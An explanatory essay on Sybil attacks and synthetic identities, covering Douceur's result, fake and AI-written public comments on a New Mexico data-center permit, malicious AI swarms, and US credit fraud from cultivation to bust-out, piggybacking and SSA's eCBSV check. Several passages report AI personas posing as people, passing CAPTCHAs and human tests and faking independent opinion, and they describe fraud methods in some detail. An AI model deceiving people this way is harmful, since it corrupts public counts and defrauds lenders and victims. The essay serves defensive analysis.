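# Sybil resistance against AI-fabricated people and histories: lessons from synthetic identity fraud

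## What a Sybil attack is and why counting people is hard

In 2026 the New Mexico Environment Department received 17,419 public comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data center for Oracle and OpenAI. The office of the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analyzed all of them. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026) reports that between 10,000 and 10,600 repeated one letter in favor of the project and came from some 9,000 internet addresses, while about 4,700 others, most of them against it, came from just 17 addresses. Counting every comment as one person gives more than 17,000 people, but leaving out both groups gives between 2,100 and 2,700. Torrez wrote that his findings did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment. Addresses alone could not settle it, because a few people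 typing under invented names would leave much the same trace as an advocacy group's server passing on letters that its members had agreed to send.

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities, which a system treats as separate participants, to sway a result that depends on counting people. Targets include comment dockets, product reviews, petitions, online votes and the human judgements that developers use to rank AI models. Even a campaign that supports a sound opinion and posts nothing false is a Sybil attack if one party poses as many people, because it makes the opinion look more widely held than it is.

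The term "Sybil attack" comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name to his colleague John Douceur, whose 2002 paper made it standard. Members of the Cypherpunks mailing list had earlier called the attack "pseudospoofing", but that term was not widely adopted.

### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur therefore distinguished an entity, the party that actually exists, from an identity, the name under which it appears, and asked how anyone could tell from a distance that two identities belong to two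 different entities.

A trusted agency can vouch for newcomers. Without one, a participant can only test newcomers directly or accept those whom established participants vouch for. Douceur examined both methods in a model that favors the defender (every message arrives, and nobody can jam the network).

A direct test has to demand something that one entity could not do twice. Douceur's example is a computational puzzle. The challenger sends a random number *y*, and the newcomer must find numbers *x* and *z* such that a scrambling function, applied to the three strung together, gives a result ending in *n* zeros. The newcomer can find them only by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single step. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of that machine can present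 ρ identities. If a cheap phone has to be able to pass, someone with the computing power of 5,000 cheap phones can pass 5,000 times. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and present any number of identities.

Vouching works no better. If participants accept anyone vouched for by *q* accepted identities, attackers who obtain *q* identities, through their numbers or spare computing power, can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. Even a single weak attacker can gain extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times, because it can present a different name to each group of *q*. Among *C* honest participants, it obtains *C*/*q* identities, rounded down. With 10,000 honest participants and 50 vouches required, one machine obtains 200 identities. A system built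 to survive as long as hostile identities stay below a third of the total then fails once one participant in 600 is hostile.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, unless all participants have nearly equal resources, all of them validate all identities simultaneously, and an identity needs more vouchers than there are hostile participants in the system. He held that no large system could meet these conditions. Prost (2026) still starts from this conclusion in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, and adds an older finding from economics that where people can easily create new names, a community has to distrust every newcomer, so honest newcomers bear some of the harm caused by dishonest ones.

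Douceur's result concerns whether an attack is possible, not what it costs, so a puzzle or fee that cannot stop an attacker may still make the attack too expensive to be worthwhile. He proved that somebody must ensure each entity has exactly one identity, but having an authority does not guarantee this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification works only if the authority gives each entity exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method of ensuring that it does.

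Many systems rely on such an authority without having chosen one. Douceur gave the example of a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the bodies that allocate addresses. He warned that an unrelated change, such as a privacy feature that lets one machine use many addresses, could remove the protection without anyone noticing. The same caution applies to the 17 addresses in New Mexico, because internet providers hand out addresses to route traffic and have never promised to give one to each person.

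### Four questions that a count of people raises

For Douceur an entity was a computer or whoever controlled it. A count of people raises more questions than he had to ask, and a check that answers one of them often gets credit for answering the rest:

1. Is there a human?
2. Is the human enrolled only once?
3. Is the human who they say they are?
4. Did they form the view themselves?

CAPTCHAs, the familiar puzzles with distorted letters or picture grids, test only whether a human is present, and for years they did so tolerably well. But *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 people could be hired to solve them for as little as one dollar per thousand. At that price, one buyer could get 10,000 accounts past the puzzles for ten dollars, with a human solving every one. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) extends the objection to newer checks. A test at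 enrollment shows that a person was present that day, but the owner of the accounts can hand them to software the next morning.

A person using their true name can still enroll more than once. Porcelli cites Meta's estimates that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about another 4% are false ones. A duplicate can carry its owner's real name and photograph. A personhood credential is a digital token that proves to a site that its holder is a real human who has not already enrolled, without revealing who they are. It leaves out the name by design, so a holder who is limited to one comment can still sign it with a state senator's name.

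The hardest of the four is whether people formed the view themselves. *Puppets or partners? (2026)* describes apps that send each supporter of a cause an AI-written caption suited to that supporter's background and tone, which the supporter then posts from a personal account. The paper calls this "cyborg propaganda". Every account belongs to a real, verified person posting under the right name, so all of them would pass a check on humanity, uniqueness or identity, and readers would still mistake one organizer's message for hundreds of independent opinions. It is unclear whether a system should try to stop this, because someone who writes poorly in the official language may use the same software to express a firm opinion of their own, and no credential can distinguish that person from someone posting a view they didn't form.

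New Mexico's own remedy is a narrow check. Since August 2026, anyone who comments with an email address has received a message asking them to confirm or disown the comment, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026). This helps a resident if someone else enters the resident's real address in the form. It doesn't stop an impostor who enters his own address, or someone who invents a person and sets up a mailbox to confirm that person's comments.

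All of this assumes that the system counts accounts or submissions. Until September 2026, the US government's comment website, regulations.gov, let anyone who attached a file declare how many people the file represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. Anyone could therefore inflate the total without using AI or inventing people. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tried this on one docket, and the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants that had actually received a little over 164,000.

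### Fake people, impersonation and recruited people

When a name in a count does not stand for an independent participant, there are several possible reasons, and they leave different evidence behind.

A fake person is an identity presented as a human being who does not exist. Renée DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* gives the example of STOIC, an Israeli company that posted AI-generated comments through accounts posing as Canadian locals, students and African Americans. In American credit fraud, the fake person also acquires a credit history. Impersonation is acting in a real person's name without their consent. KSFR, in *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026), reported that letters supporting Project Jupiter appeared on the state's portal after canvassers approached residents in at least three cities. Torrez's office later traced 22 comments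 in the names of officials, local governments and organizations to one computer.

A person who is impersonated may notice and complain, but nobody complains on behalf of a fake person. By early August 2026, people had told the New Mexico department that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments might be fraudulent. Two months later, Torrez asked it to set aside the thousands of comments he had flagged and mark them as unverified. These figures are consistent because the 42 are only the cases in which a real person found out and reported it. They are roughly a minimum for impersonation, not an estimate of the number of fake people.

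Somebody may also pay or prompt real people to take part. A member who clicks "send" on an organization's prepared letter is one person with one comment, and American regulators have long received such letters in bulk. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), therefore treated mass campaigns separately from comments under false names. Its third category, computer-generated comments, describes how someone produced the text rather than who sent it, so it can overlap with either of the others. But payment can also turn real people into a Sybil attack. Porcelli mentions Idena, a network that verified its members as human by having them all take a test at the same time. Members then rented their keys to what he calls puppeteers, so one party operated many keys that each belonged to a different human. Whether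 paid or prompted people count as separate participants depends on whether each person can still choose what their account does.

Software agents complicate this further. DiResta distinguishes between an agent acting as a person, on behalf of a person, and instead of a person. She describes one that replied in her group chat for its owner, who had given it access to his WhatsApp account. The owner was a real person, correctly named and in the group only once, but it is unclear whether the reply was his.

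### What AI changed, and what it did not

Douceur opens his paper with a remark by Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy were the real limit for most attackers. The Russian Internet Research Agency used human staff to run its 2016 operation on Twitter. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research in which 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as an illustration of the cost of human labor and how slowly it adapts, though they don't attribute the result to technical weakness alone.

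AI can now do most of that labor cheaply. In one experiment that Porcelli cites, judges talked with both a real person and a model playing a humanlike persona, and they picked the model as the human 73% of the time. In another, 4,600 participants could not detect self-descriptions that a language model had written. A program now passes every challenge of a widely used CAPTCHA in no more attempts than a person needs. DiResta notes that generative tools also produce photorealistic identity papers for sites that ask for an upload, and that video and voice filters let a caller look and sound like someone else on a live call.

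One operator can also run many such personas at once. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. They argue that a single adversary could operate thousands of these agents. Such swarms undermine the usual detection method, which looks for accounts too similar in wording or timing to be independent. They also make counting opinions less useful, because the averaged judgement of a crowd can beat that of experts only when its members judge independently, and a thousand personas under one operator all repeat the same judgement.

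It is less clear how much of this has happened. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of increasing autonomy: people using AI to write content; sets of distinct synthetic personas that people still direct; agents that adjust a campaign with reduced supervision; and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. They expect mixed teams of humans and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. They also caution that experiments with small models on ordinary hardware have measured the cost of producing political messages, not of running a complete campaign.

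The lack of autonomous swarms is only modestly reassuring, though, to someone who has to protect a count. One person with a language model can already use the ladder's lower levels to produce the distinct names and paragraphs needed to fill a comment docket, even if winning an argument in a hostile forum may take an agent that adapts.

A model can write ten years of a person's diary in minutes, but it cannot make a bank's or a telephone company's own files show ten years of dealings with that person. This is why several designs for checking visitors rely on an existing account, subscription or phone number. Porcelli objects that these anchors cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. Relying on an account's age has another weakness, because waiting costs almost nothing per identity. A thousand accounts opened today will all be a year old in a year, and agents with persistent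 memories can make them all look regularly used in the meantime. A rule that admits only old accounts will therefore stop an attacker who started last week but do much less against one who planned ahead. Some attackers skip the wait by buying or borrowing a record that someone else built.

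## How fabricated people obtained credit histories

American lenders judge a stranger mostly by records that other companies keep. Lenders tell credit bureaus what each customer has borrowed and repaid. Three bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) cover the whole country. Each bureau gathers these reports into a credit file for each person, and scoring companies use the file to calculate a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Since lenders make the entries, applicants cannot write a good history for themselves. Fraudsters nevertheless obtained good histories for thousands of synthetic identities, which are fake people assembled from invented and sometimes real personal data in order to commit fraud.

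### How a credit file begins

A credit bureau creates a file on an American when a company first sends it information that matches nobody in its records, rather than automatically at birth or adulthood. *Becoming Credit Visible*, a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that credit cards are the most common trigger, followed by student loans. People in poorer neighborhoods are more likely than those in richer ones to enter the records through a debt collector or a public record. About 15% of people opened their first account jointly with another borrower, and a further 9.6% acquired a file when someone added them to an existing account, so roughly one consumer in four starts out relying on somebody else's credit.

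A rejected credit application can also create a credit file. When someone applies for a card, the lender requests that person's record from a credit bureau, which logs the request as an inquiry. If the bureau has no file matching the applicant's details, it treats the applicant as new and creates one. The lender will typically reject an applicant with no history, but the file remains. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes this file as the fake person's "proof" of existence, although it records only a lender's inquiry and nobody has established that the applicant is real.

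Real newcomers bring very little more than invented ones. *Building Credit Histories* (Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones, 2026) studied 500,000 new borrowers in TransUnion's records. These borrowers had 1.2 accounts on average, the oldest typically less than three months old. Those with a credit card could borrow about $2,900 on their cards, compared with $27,300 for established borrowers. A file with so few accounts, known as a thin file, gives a lender almost no way to tell a real newcomer from an invented one. A lender that refused everyone with a thin file would shut out young people and recent immigrants.

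### From first application to bust-out

In ordinary identity theft, the fraudster impersonates a real person, whereas a synthetic identity has its own name. The Federal Reserve says fraudsters made synthetic identities by inventing every detail, altering a real person's details, or combining real details with false ones. It gives the example of Sam, a married 30-year-old copywriter with two children, whose Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old and came from a data breach. Sam has a post office box, false identity papers, and social media accounts with photographs of other people.

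Fraudsters could buy personal data cheaply. A 2019 price list from Experian, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, lists a stolen Social Security number at $1 and a complete bundle of one person's data at $30. A repayment record was harder to get because somebody had to build or borrow one.

Fraudsters began by applying for credit in the fake person's name. The first lender usually refused, but the application created a credit file. They kept applying until a lender agreed, sometimes one that specialized in risky borrowers. In the next stage, called cultivation, they borrowed and repaid on time for months or even years, and lenders raised their limits and opened more accounts for them. Once the limits were high enough, the fraudsters borrowed everything they could and disappeared, which the industry calls a bust-out. Before disappearing, some cleared a balance with a false claim of identity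 theft or a bad check and then borrowed the money again.

Fraudsters who built up credit before defaulting took far more than they would have by defaulting on their first card. Auriemma Group, a consultancy, put the average unpaid balance at more than $15,000 per case in 2016, about five times the card borrowing limit of the new borrowers whom Kovrijnykh and colleagues studied. The ratio is rough because the two figures cover different years and possibly different kinds of account.

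Cultivation also hid the fraud from lenders looking for signs of trouble, because a cultivated account shows none until its last weeks. The fraud-detection firm ID Analytics estimated that traditional fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants it had identified as likely synthetic identities. The Federal Reserve repeats this figure as evidence that lenders undercount the fraud, but it deserves less weight because ID Analytics itself decided which applicants were synthetic. The estimate shows that its method and the older models flagged different applicants, and some of those its method flagged may have been real people.

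### Why nobody noticed

The Social Security Administration created Social Security numbers in 1936 to track each worker's earnings and benefits. Because nearly everyone has a number and it rarely changes over a lifetime, government agencies and private companies adopted it as a general identifier. It appeared in many files and, for a time, on driver's licenses and school cards. Yet lenders also treated knowledge of the number as evidence that an applicant was its owner, which makes sense only if few other people know it.

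The Social Security Administration could check whether a name, birth date and Social Security number belonged together. From 2008 it did this for paying subscribers, but only with the number holder's written consent, and an electronic version became possible only after Congress passed a law in 2018. Most lenders instead compared applications with the credit bureaus' files, which for a fake person came from the fraudster's own earlier applications.

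The first three digits of a Social Security number used to indicate the area where the holder had applied for it, which gave lenders one crude way to check an applicant's story. On June 25, 2011, the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random to protect their integrity and make the supply last longer. This made geographic checks useless for newly issued numbers, and numbers that the agency had never issued became harder to spot. ID Analytics later estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities used a randomized number. Douceur had warned that an unrelated change could remove a protection in this way.

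Random assignment made the fraud harder to detect, but it cannot have been the original cause. The largest ring that prosecutors have described had been operating for years before the change, using numbers that the government had not yet issued. Prosecutors charged its members in 2013.

Bureaus and lenders also generally presumed that the first person to establish credit under a Social Security number was its owner. Anyone who claimed the number later had to prove their identity, even if the government had issued it to them. This works well when the real owner establishes credit first, as most adults do. Children establish credit much later, so fraudsters who used real numbers favored theirs, along with those of elderly and homeless people who seldom checked their credit. A fraudster could use a child's number for a fake person for more than a decade before its owner applied for a car loan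 or a student loan.

Those owners then had to persuade a bureau that the long, well-documented history in its files belonged to a person who did not exist. They did not owe the debts, but some had to pay lawyers, and the Federal Reserve also lists rejected tax returns, refused disability benefits and errors in health records among the consequences. No one knows how many children this has happened to. The often-cited figure of more than a million child victims in 2017 comes from Javelin Strategy & Research and covers every kind of identity fraud.

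### Borrowed history

Fraudsters could build a fake person's credit history faster by adding that person as an authorized user on an account that somebody else had kept in good order for years. An authorized user may use an account without being liable for its debts. A rule against sex discrimination created this opportunity. In the early 1970s, many married women could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in the husband's name. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, therefore requires lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorized user and to consider that account when the spouse applies for credit.

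Lenders found it simplest to report every authorized user without marking which were spouses. Scoring companies could not tell spouses from other users, so they generally counted all such accounts in full. The bureaus copied the account's whole history into the new user's file, regardless of when the user had joined. Experian's *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?* still tells readers new to credit that joining an account could add years of payments to their record.

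Piggybacking means being added to a stranger's account to benefit from its history. Companies sold this openly from 2007. The customer paid a fee, part of which went to the account holder. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so there was little risk that they would spend on the holder's account.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, measured how much such an arrangement could change a score. They added one account to each of 232,467 people's credit records from 2003. To find something close to the largest possible gain, they gave the account a March 1987 opening date, a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. Its scores rank people from 0 to 100, so a quarter of people score 25 or less.

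The extra account raised scores by 6.9 points on average. For people whose oldest account was under two years old, the average gain was 22.4 points, from 37.9 to 60.3. This moved them from well below the population's median score to well above it without their having repaid anything. People with one or two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0.

Lenders group borrowers into risk classes, so a gain matters to a borrower if it moves them into a better class. The added account moved more than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest class, into the next class up. Among subprime borrowers with thin files, about half moved up, including a few who rose two classes. But only 7.9% of subprime borrowers who had been seriously late at least twice in the previous two years moved up. Borrowed history therefore helped people with little credit history much more than people with a bad one.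 This suited fraudsters, because a fake person starts with an empty record and no missed payments.

The simulation covered only people who already had at least one account of their own, so it does not apply to a fake person in the first weeks after a refused application. It also simulated the effect of an unusually good account. The authorized-user accounts that people in the sample actually had were mostly less impressive, and added an average of half a point to their scores. Fraudsters still used the method, and ID Analytics estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities had piggybacked. Some piggybacked on other synthetic identities that had already built up a good record, so one identity built up over a long time could supply a history to several fake people.

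More recently, researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison analyzed 16 years of credit data on young adults whose relatives had added them to a credit card, according to the personal-finance site Money (2026). They entered the credit market with scores about 30 points higher than others their age, on a scale of 300 to 850. The gain ranged from 22 to 42 points depending on how long they had been on the card. They were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage.

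The researchers then compared them with people who had the same initial score but had earned it themselves. Those with borrowed histories were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt, and the difference rose to 1.7 to 1.9 points for those with the longest borrowed histories. So a score based partly on a relative's record overstates how reliably its owner will repay. The differences are modest because nearly all of these young people are real borrowers who mean to pay, whereas a good score is entirely misleading for a synthetic identity that is heading for a bust-out.

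Money also reported that the inflated scores fell after a few years to levels that better reflected their owners' creditworthiness, by which time the owners already had their loans. Bach, Campa and colleagues also found in *Born to be (sub)Prime* that inherited histories raise initial scores, but they describe those scores as very persistent. Even if Money is right about young adults, a correction that takes years is too slow to stop someone who needs a high score only until they get their next few credit cards.

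About one in ten new credit files begins with borrowed history, so lenders cannot treat borrowed history as a sign of fraud. In June 2026, all the major card issuers that NerdWallet surveyed still reported authorized users to all three credit bureaus, although scoring changes have reduced the benefit of being added to a stranger's account.

### How one lender's trust spread to others

Once a fake person had one card, a second was easier to get, and the second could also raise the limit on the first. Kovrijnykh and colleagues documented this pattern among ordinary borrowers, using data on a million anonymous people from 2014 to 2017. Half were new borrowers, whose oldest account was at most six months old at the start, and half were established. The researchers compared how limits on existing cards changed between 2014 and 2015 for people who opened another card and people who didn't.

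| Growth in limits on existing cards, 2014 to 2015 | Opened another card | Opened no other card |
|---|---|---|
| New borrowers | 142.60% | 22.58% |
| Established borrowers | 5.75% | −2.55% |

Existing lenders more than doubled the limits of new borrowers who had opened another card, before the borrower could have built any record of repayment on it. In the bureau's annual snapshot, taken in September 2015, limits on older cards had grown by an average of 225% among new borrowers who had opened their latest card in July, compared with 101% among those who would open one in November. A borrower's habits are unlikely to change that sharply within four months, but in September other lenders could see the July card, and the November card did not yet exist.

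The researchers' explanation is that each lender has private information from its own statistical models and data sources, and can see on the credit file when another lender has approved an applicant. Suppose half of new applicants will repay, and each lender's private check passes everyone who will repay and a quarter of those who won't. An applicant who passes one lender's check then has an 80% chance of repaying. If that lender learns that a second lender, using different information, has passed the same person, the chance rises to 94%, so it is reasonable to offer a higher limit.

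This reasoning assumes that the second approval is independent evidence. That assumption fails if a fraudster applies to lender after lender until one agrees. With the same numbers, a bad applicant who tries ten lenders has a 94% chance of getting past at least one, so an approval is very weak evidence and should raise the first lender's confidence in the applicant only from 80% to 81%. Credit files record inquiries, so a careful lender can see the failed attempts and discount the approval. But lenders' checks are also less independent than they look when they all start from the same fabricated file, because ten lenders may then approve a fake person for the same reason.

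Kovrijnykh and colleagues considered other explanations for the pattern. People who need money might open a new card and ask their old lender for more at the same time, but the unused part of their limits grew in much the same way, which would be unexpected if they were short of credit. A lender might also raise a limit to keep its card the one that the customer uses most. The data do not rule this out, but it would not explain why, among new borrowers who opened a second card, those who got a larger limit on it were less likely to fall behind later. This result suggests that, on average, lenders were right to trust one another's decisions about new borrowers. The study could not identify fake people, who benefited from this trust even though it served lenders well with almost everyone else.

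### The ring charged in 2013

On February 5, 2013, federal agents arrested 13 people in four states, and prosecutors charged 18 in all with inventing 7,000 people to obtain credit cards, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Eighteen People Charged in International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (2013). The Federal Reserve later reported that the ring had operated for ten years across 28 states and eight countries. Its members combined unissued Social Security numbers with invented personal details to make more than 7,000 synthetic identities, which they used to obtain more than 25,000 cards.

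The ring mostly followed the course already described, on a larger scale. Its cards began with low limits, which it raised by making small purchases and regular payments. It placed classified advertisements offering to pay people to add its fake persons to their accounts, and some who answered did not know what they were helping with. It kept 1,800 mailing addresses, so each served about four identities on average, no more than a family home would. Sharing addresses in this way is identity amortization, the saving an attacker makes when one paid-for resource supports several identities.

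The ring's 80 sham companies did little or no real business, but they had accounts with card payment processors. This let the ring charge its fake customers' cards for sales that never happened and collect the money. When a processor noticed and closed an account, the ring set up another company.

Some of these companies also granted credit to the fake people and reported it to the bureaus. They reported fictitious debts as paid off, and they backdated account openings so that a recently invented person appeared to be a long-standing customer. Because of the backdating, the ring did not have to wait for accounts to age. A bureau that accepts a lender's opening date without checking it has only the lender's word for the account's age. A credit file is hard to forge because independent companies write it, but this safeguard fails if a forger can register as one of those companies. Douceur found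 the same weakness in systems where computers vouch for one another.

The known losses exceeded $200 million, or roughly $8,000 a card and $28,600 an identity. The loss per identity was nearly twice Auriemma's average for a single case in 2016. Some in the industry have speculated that the true loss was close to $1 billion, or about $40,000 a card, which is possible only if the ring cleared and reused its cards many times or obtained far more of them than investigators found. Evidence supports only the lower figure, which is a minimum because investigators could count only what they could trace through ten years of transactions.

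Most of the defendants pleaded guilty to charges including bank fraud and wire fraud, and most served time. Prosecutors dropped the indictments in a few cases.

### Early estimates of the loss

The best-known national figure is Auriemma's estimate that synthetic identities cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, up to 20% of their credit losses. At its average of more than $15,000 a case, this implies at most 400,000 bust-outs that year. Both numbers were weak even when they were new, and they are now a decade old, so they don't measure the present scale of the fraud.

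The estimate left out auto lenders and the losses of merchants who issued store cards, which makes it too low. Other problems could make it too high or too low. When a borrower stops paying and cannot be found, the lender cannot tell without investigating whether the borrower never existed or was a real person who ran out of money. Investigating costs more than many unpaid balances are worth, and some lenders recorded such defaults as credit losses while others recorded them as fraud.

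In 2019 the Federal Reserve remarked that asking numerous experts to define synthetic identity fraud produced almost as many definitions as experts. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud* dates the industry definition to April 2021, five years after the losses that Auriemma estimated. The definition covers any use of a combination of personal data to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain, which includes much more than unpaid credit cards. McKinsey's often-quoted description of synthetic identity fraud as the fastest-growing financial crime in the United States also deserves caution, because a growth rate requires two measurements made in the same way, and in 2019 the industry had not yet agreed on how to measure the fraud.

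## What lenders and governments did about it, and what worked

Since 2007, the credit industry and the US government have tried to check Social Security numbers with the agency that issues them and to reduce the value of a borrowed credit history. Lenders have also learned to search for groups of fake people among their own customers. Most of these measures are well reasoned, but there is little evidence that they reduced fraud.

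### Asking the agency that issued the number

The most direct way to check a Social Security number is to ask the Social Security Administration (SSA) whose number it is. In 2018 Congress told SSA to let lenders do this electronically and in real time. SSA opened the resulting service, electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV), to a pilot group in June 2020 and to all eligible companies in February 2022. Only financial institutions and companies working for them are eligible.

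An applicant gives a lender a name, a birth date and a Social Security number, and signs a consent form. The lender, or a company acting for it, sends the three items to SSA, which automatically compares them with its records. SSA answers "yes" only if all three match. It also reports whether its records show that the number's holder has died.

Sam, the Federal Reserve's invented copywriter, would fail this check because SSA's records link his number to a five-year-old with a different name and birth date. The 7,000 identities of the ring charged in 2013 would also have failed, because the government had not yet issued their numbers. But a fraudster who has bought a real person's complete details will get a "yes", because those details match SSA's records. SSA's user agreement states that a match does not prove who the applicant is and forbids companies from advertising the service as identity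 verification.

The service also doesn't find fake people who already have accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) explains that lenders may use it only for new applications, because privacy law prevents SSA from releasing information without the person's consent. Fraudsters who had built up fake people before 2020 could therefore keep those accounts open until they ran up the credit and stopped paying.

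SSA interprets consent strictly. The form must name the lender, state a purpose and set a time limit, although a typed name or a click on an "I agree" button can count as the signature. SSA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that people should know exactly what they are letting SSA disclose because they cannot opt out of Social Security or limit what it holds about them. Companies interviewed for GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) objected that the form was hard to fit into the systems that shops use to process card applications. Car buyers often apply for a loan before anyone knows which lender will want to check the number, so the form cannot name one.

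Requiring consent protects real people's records, but a fraudster can sign for a fake person. SSA answers the lender's query without seeing the consent form, which the lender keeps, and an accounting firm reviews compliance later. SSA's *Justification for Non-Substantive Changes for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification* (2025) puts the rate of violations at 8%, which the agency judged acceptable. The agency also allowed up to five years, instead of three, for the first audit of lenders that reach the service through another company.

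The 2018 law required users to pay the whole cost of the service, so fees rose when it attracted fewer users than SSA had expected. SSA had forecast that 123 direct users would make 1.1 billion checks a year. GAO found that by 2023 the service had 25, which made 76.8 million checks, 7% of the forecast. SSA had recovered 40% of the roughly $62 million it had spent, and it raised fees, in some cases more than tenfold. Nine users' subscriptions came up for renewal around the July 2023 increase. Three cancelled, although one of them had opened a new subscription under another legal entity to keep the old price. Three more bought fewer checks, and one bought more. Several companies told GAO that they now used the service mainly for riskier customers or products.

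SSA cut its fees twice in 2025. Under the current fee list, in SSA's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, a company making seven million checks still pays more than eleven times what it would have paid in 2019.

| Checks a year | Annual fee, December 2019 | Annual fee, July 2023 | Annual fee, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | $3,030 | $7,000 | $5,100 |
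| 70,000 | $14,300 | $130,000 | $37,125 |
| 700,000 | $276,500 | $630,000 | $470,000 |
| 7 million | $276,500 | $4,500,000 | $3,206,250 |
| 70 million | $860,000 | $8,250,000 | $5,878,125 |

Besides the service's direct users, about 946 financial institutions used it through intermediaries in 2023 and accounted for 87% of the checks. SSA's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification* reports 58 million checks for 2024, about a quarter fewer than the year before, and says SSA had still not recovered $25.5 million of the cost.

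Another complaint, from ten of the 16 companies that GAO interviewed, was that a bare "no" was of limited use. A mistyped digit, or a name that differs from the one in SSA's records, produced the same answer as an invented person. Since fake people are a small share of applicants, mismatches from real applicants can easily outnumber those from fake ones. One company limited its use of the service because it did not want to turn away legitimate customers.

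SSA resisted giving more detail, partly because fraudsters who learned how it matched records could adjust their information until they got a "yes". But since May 31, 2025, according to SSA's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*, it has identified the item that failed to match with every "no", though lenders must not tell the applicant which item it was.

That restriction protects the system only if the companies with access are honest. SSA officials told GAO that they had no authority to penalize a company that connected for malicious purposes and dissolved itself before an audit. The danger is realistic, since the ring charged in 2013 ran 80 sham companies. Admitting more kinds of company could increase it. In January 2026, SSA gave GAO a plan to open the service to companies outside finance by June, but according to its website, SSA still restricted the service to financial institutions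 and their agents in September. There is also a good case for wider access, because the Federal Reserve's experts expected fraudsters to respond to the service by creating fake people at organizations that could not use it. They suggested admitting telephone companies, medical providers and insurers.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of eCBSV's effect on fraud. In 2024 GAO found that SSA had no measure of the service's benefit, and suggested tracking the annual change in the rate of synthetic identity fraud that financial institutions report. The measures SSA adopted in December 2025 cover uptime, response times and enrollment speed. SSA also set goals for costs and the number of checks, but none for fraud. Its 2025 user agreement forbids lenders from publishing any analysis or research on the answers they receive, which seems to rule out a published before-and-after comparison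 by the companies best placed to make one.

The service may still be worth its price. SSA's *Notice of Tier Subscription Expansion and Fee Decrease* (2025) reports that users paid about $16.1 million in fees in the 2024 fiscal year. At Auriemma's average loss of $15,000 a case, preventing 1,073 bust-outs would cover that sum, or one for every 54,000 checks. SentiLink, which sells fraud detection, found synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts. If 0.3% of the people checked were fake, 54,000 checks would include 162 fake people, and the service would cover its fees by stopping just one whom the lender would otherwise have accepted. This calculation relies on two industry estimates and omits the cost of collecting consent and the business lost when a lender turns away a genuine customer. Still, the margin is wide enough that the lack of evidence is a poor reason to conclude that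 the service does not work.

### Discounting borrowed history

Scoring companies could act against piggybacking without the government's help, because they decided how much an authorized-user account counted. In 2007 Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced that the score's next version, FICO 08, would ignore such accounts. A rented history would then not have helped an applicant with any lender that used the new score.

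Several banks objected because they had relied on the FICO score to meet their legal duty to consider credit accounts that an applicant shared with a spouse, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. The credit bureaus' files did not show which authorized users were spouses, so Fair Isaac could not exclude only the strangers. In July 2008, before the new score reached the market, Fair Isaac (2008) restored authorized-user accounts to the score. It said that a new method would greatly reduce the effect of tampering while letting genuine users benefit from shared accounts, and estimated that more than 50 million Americans were genuine authorized users.

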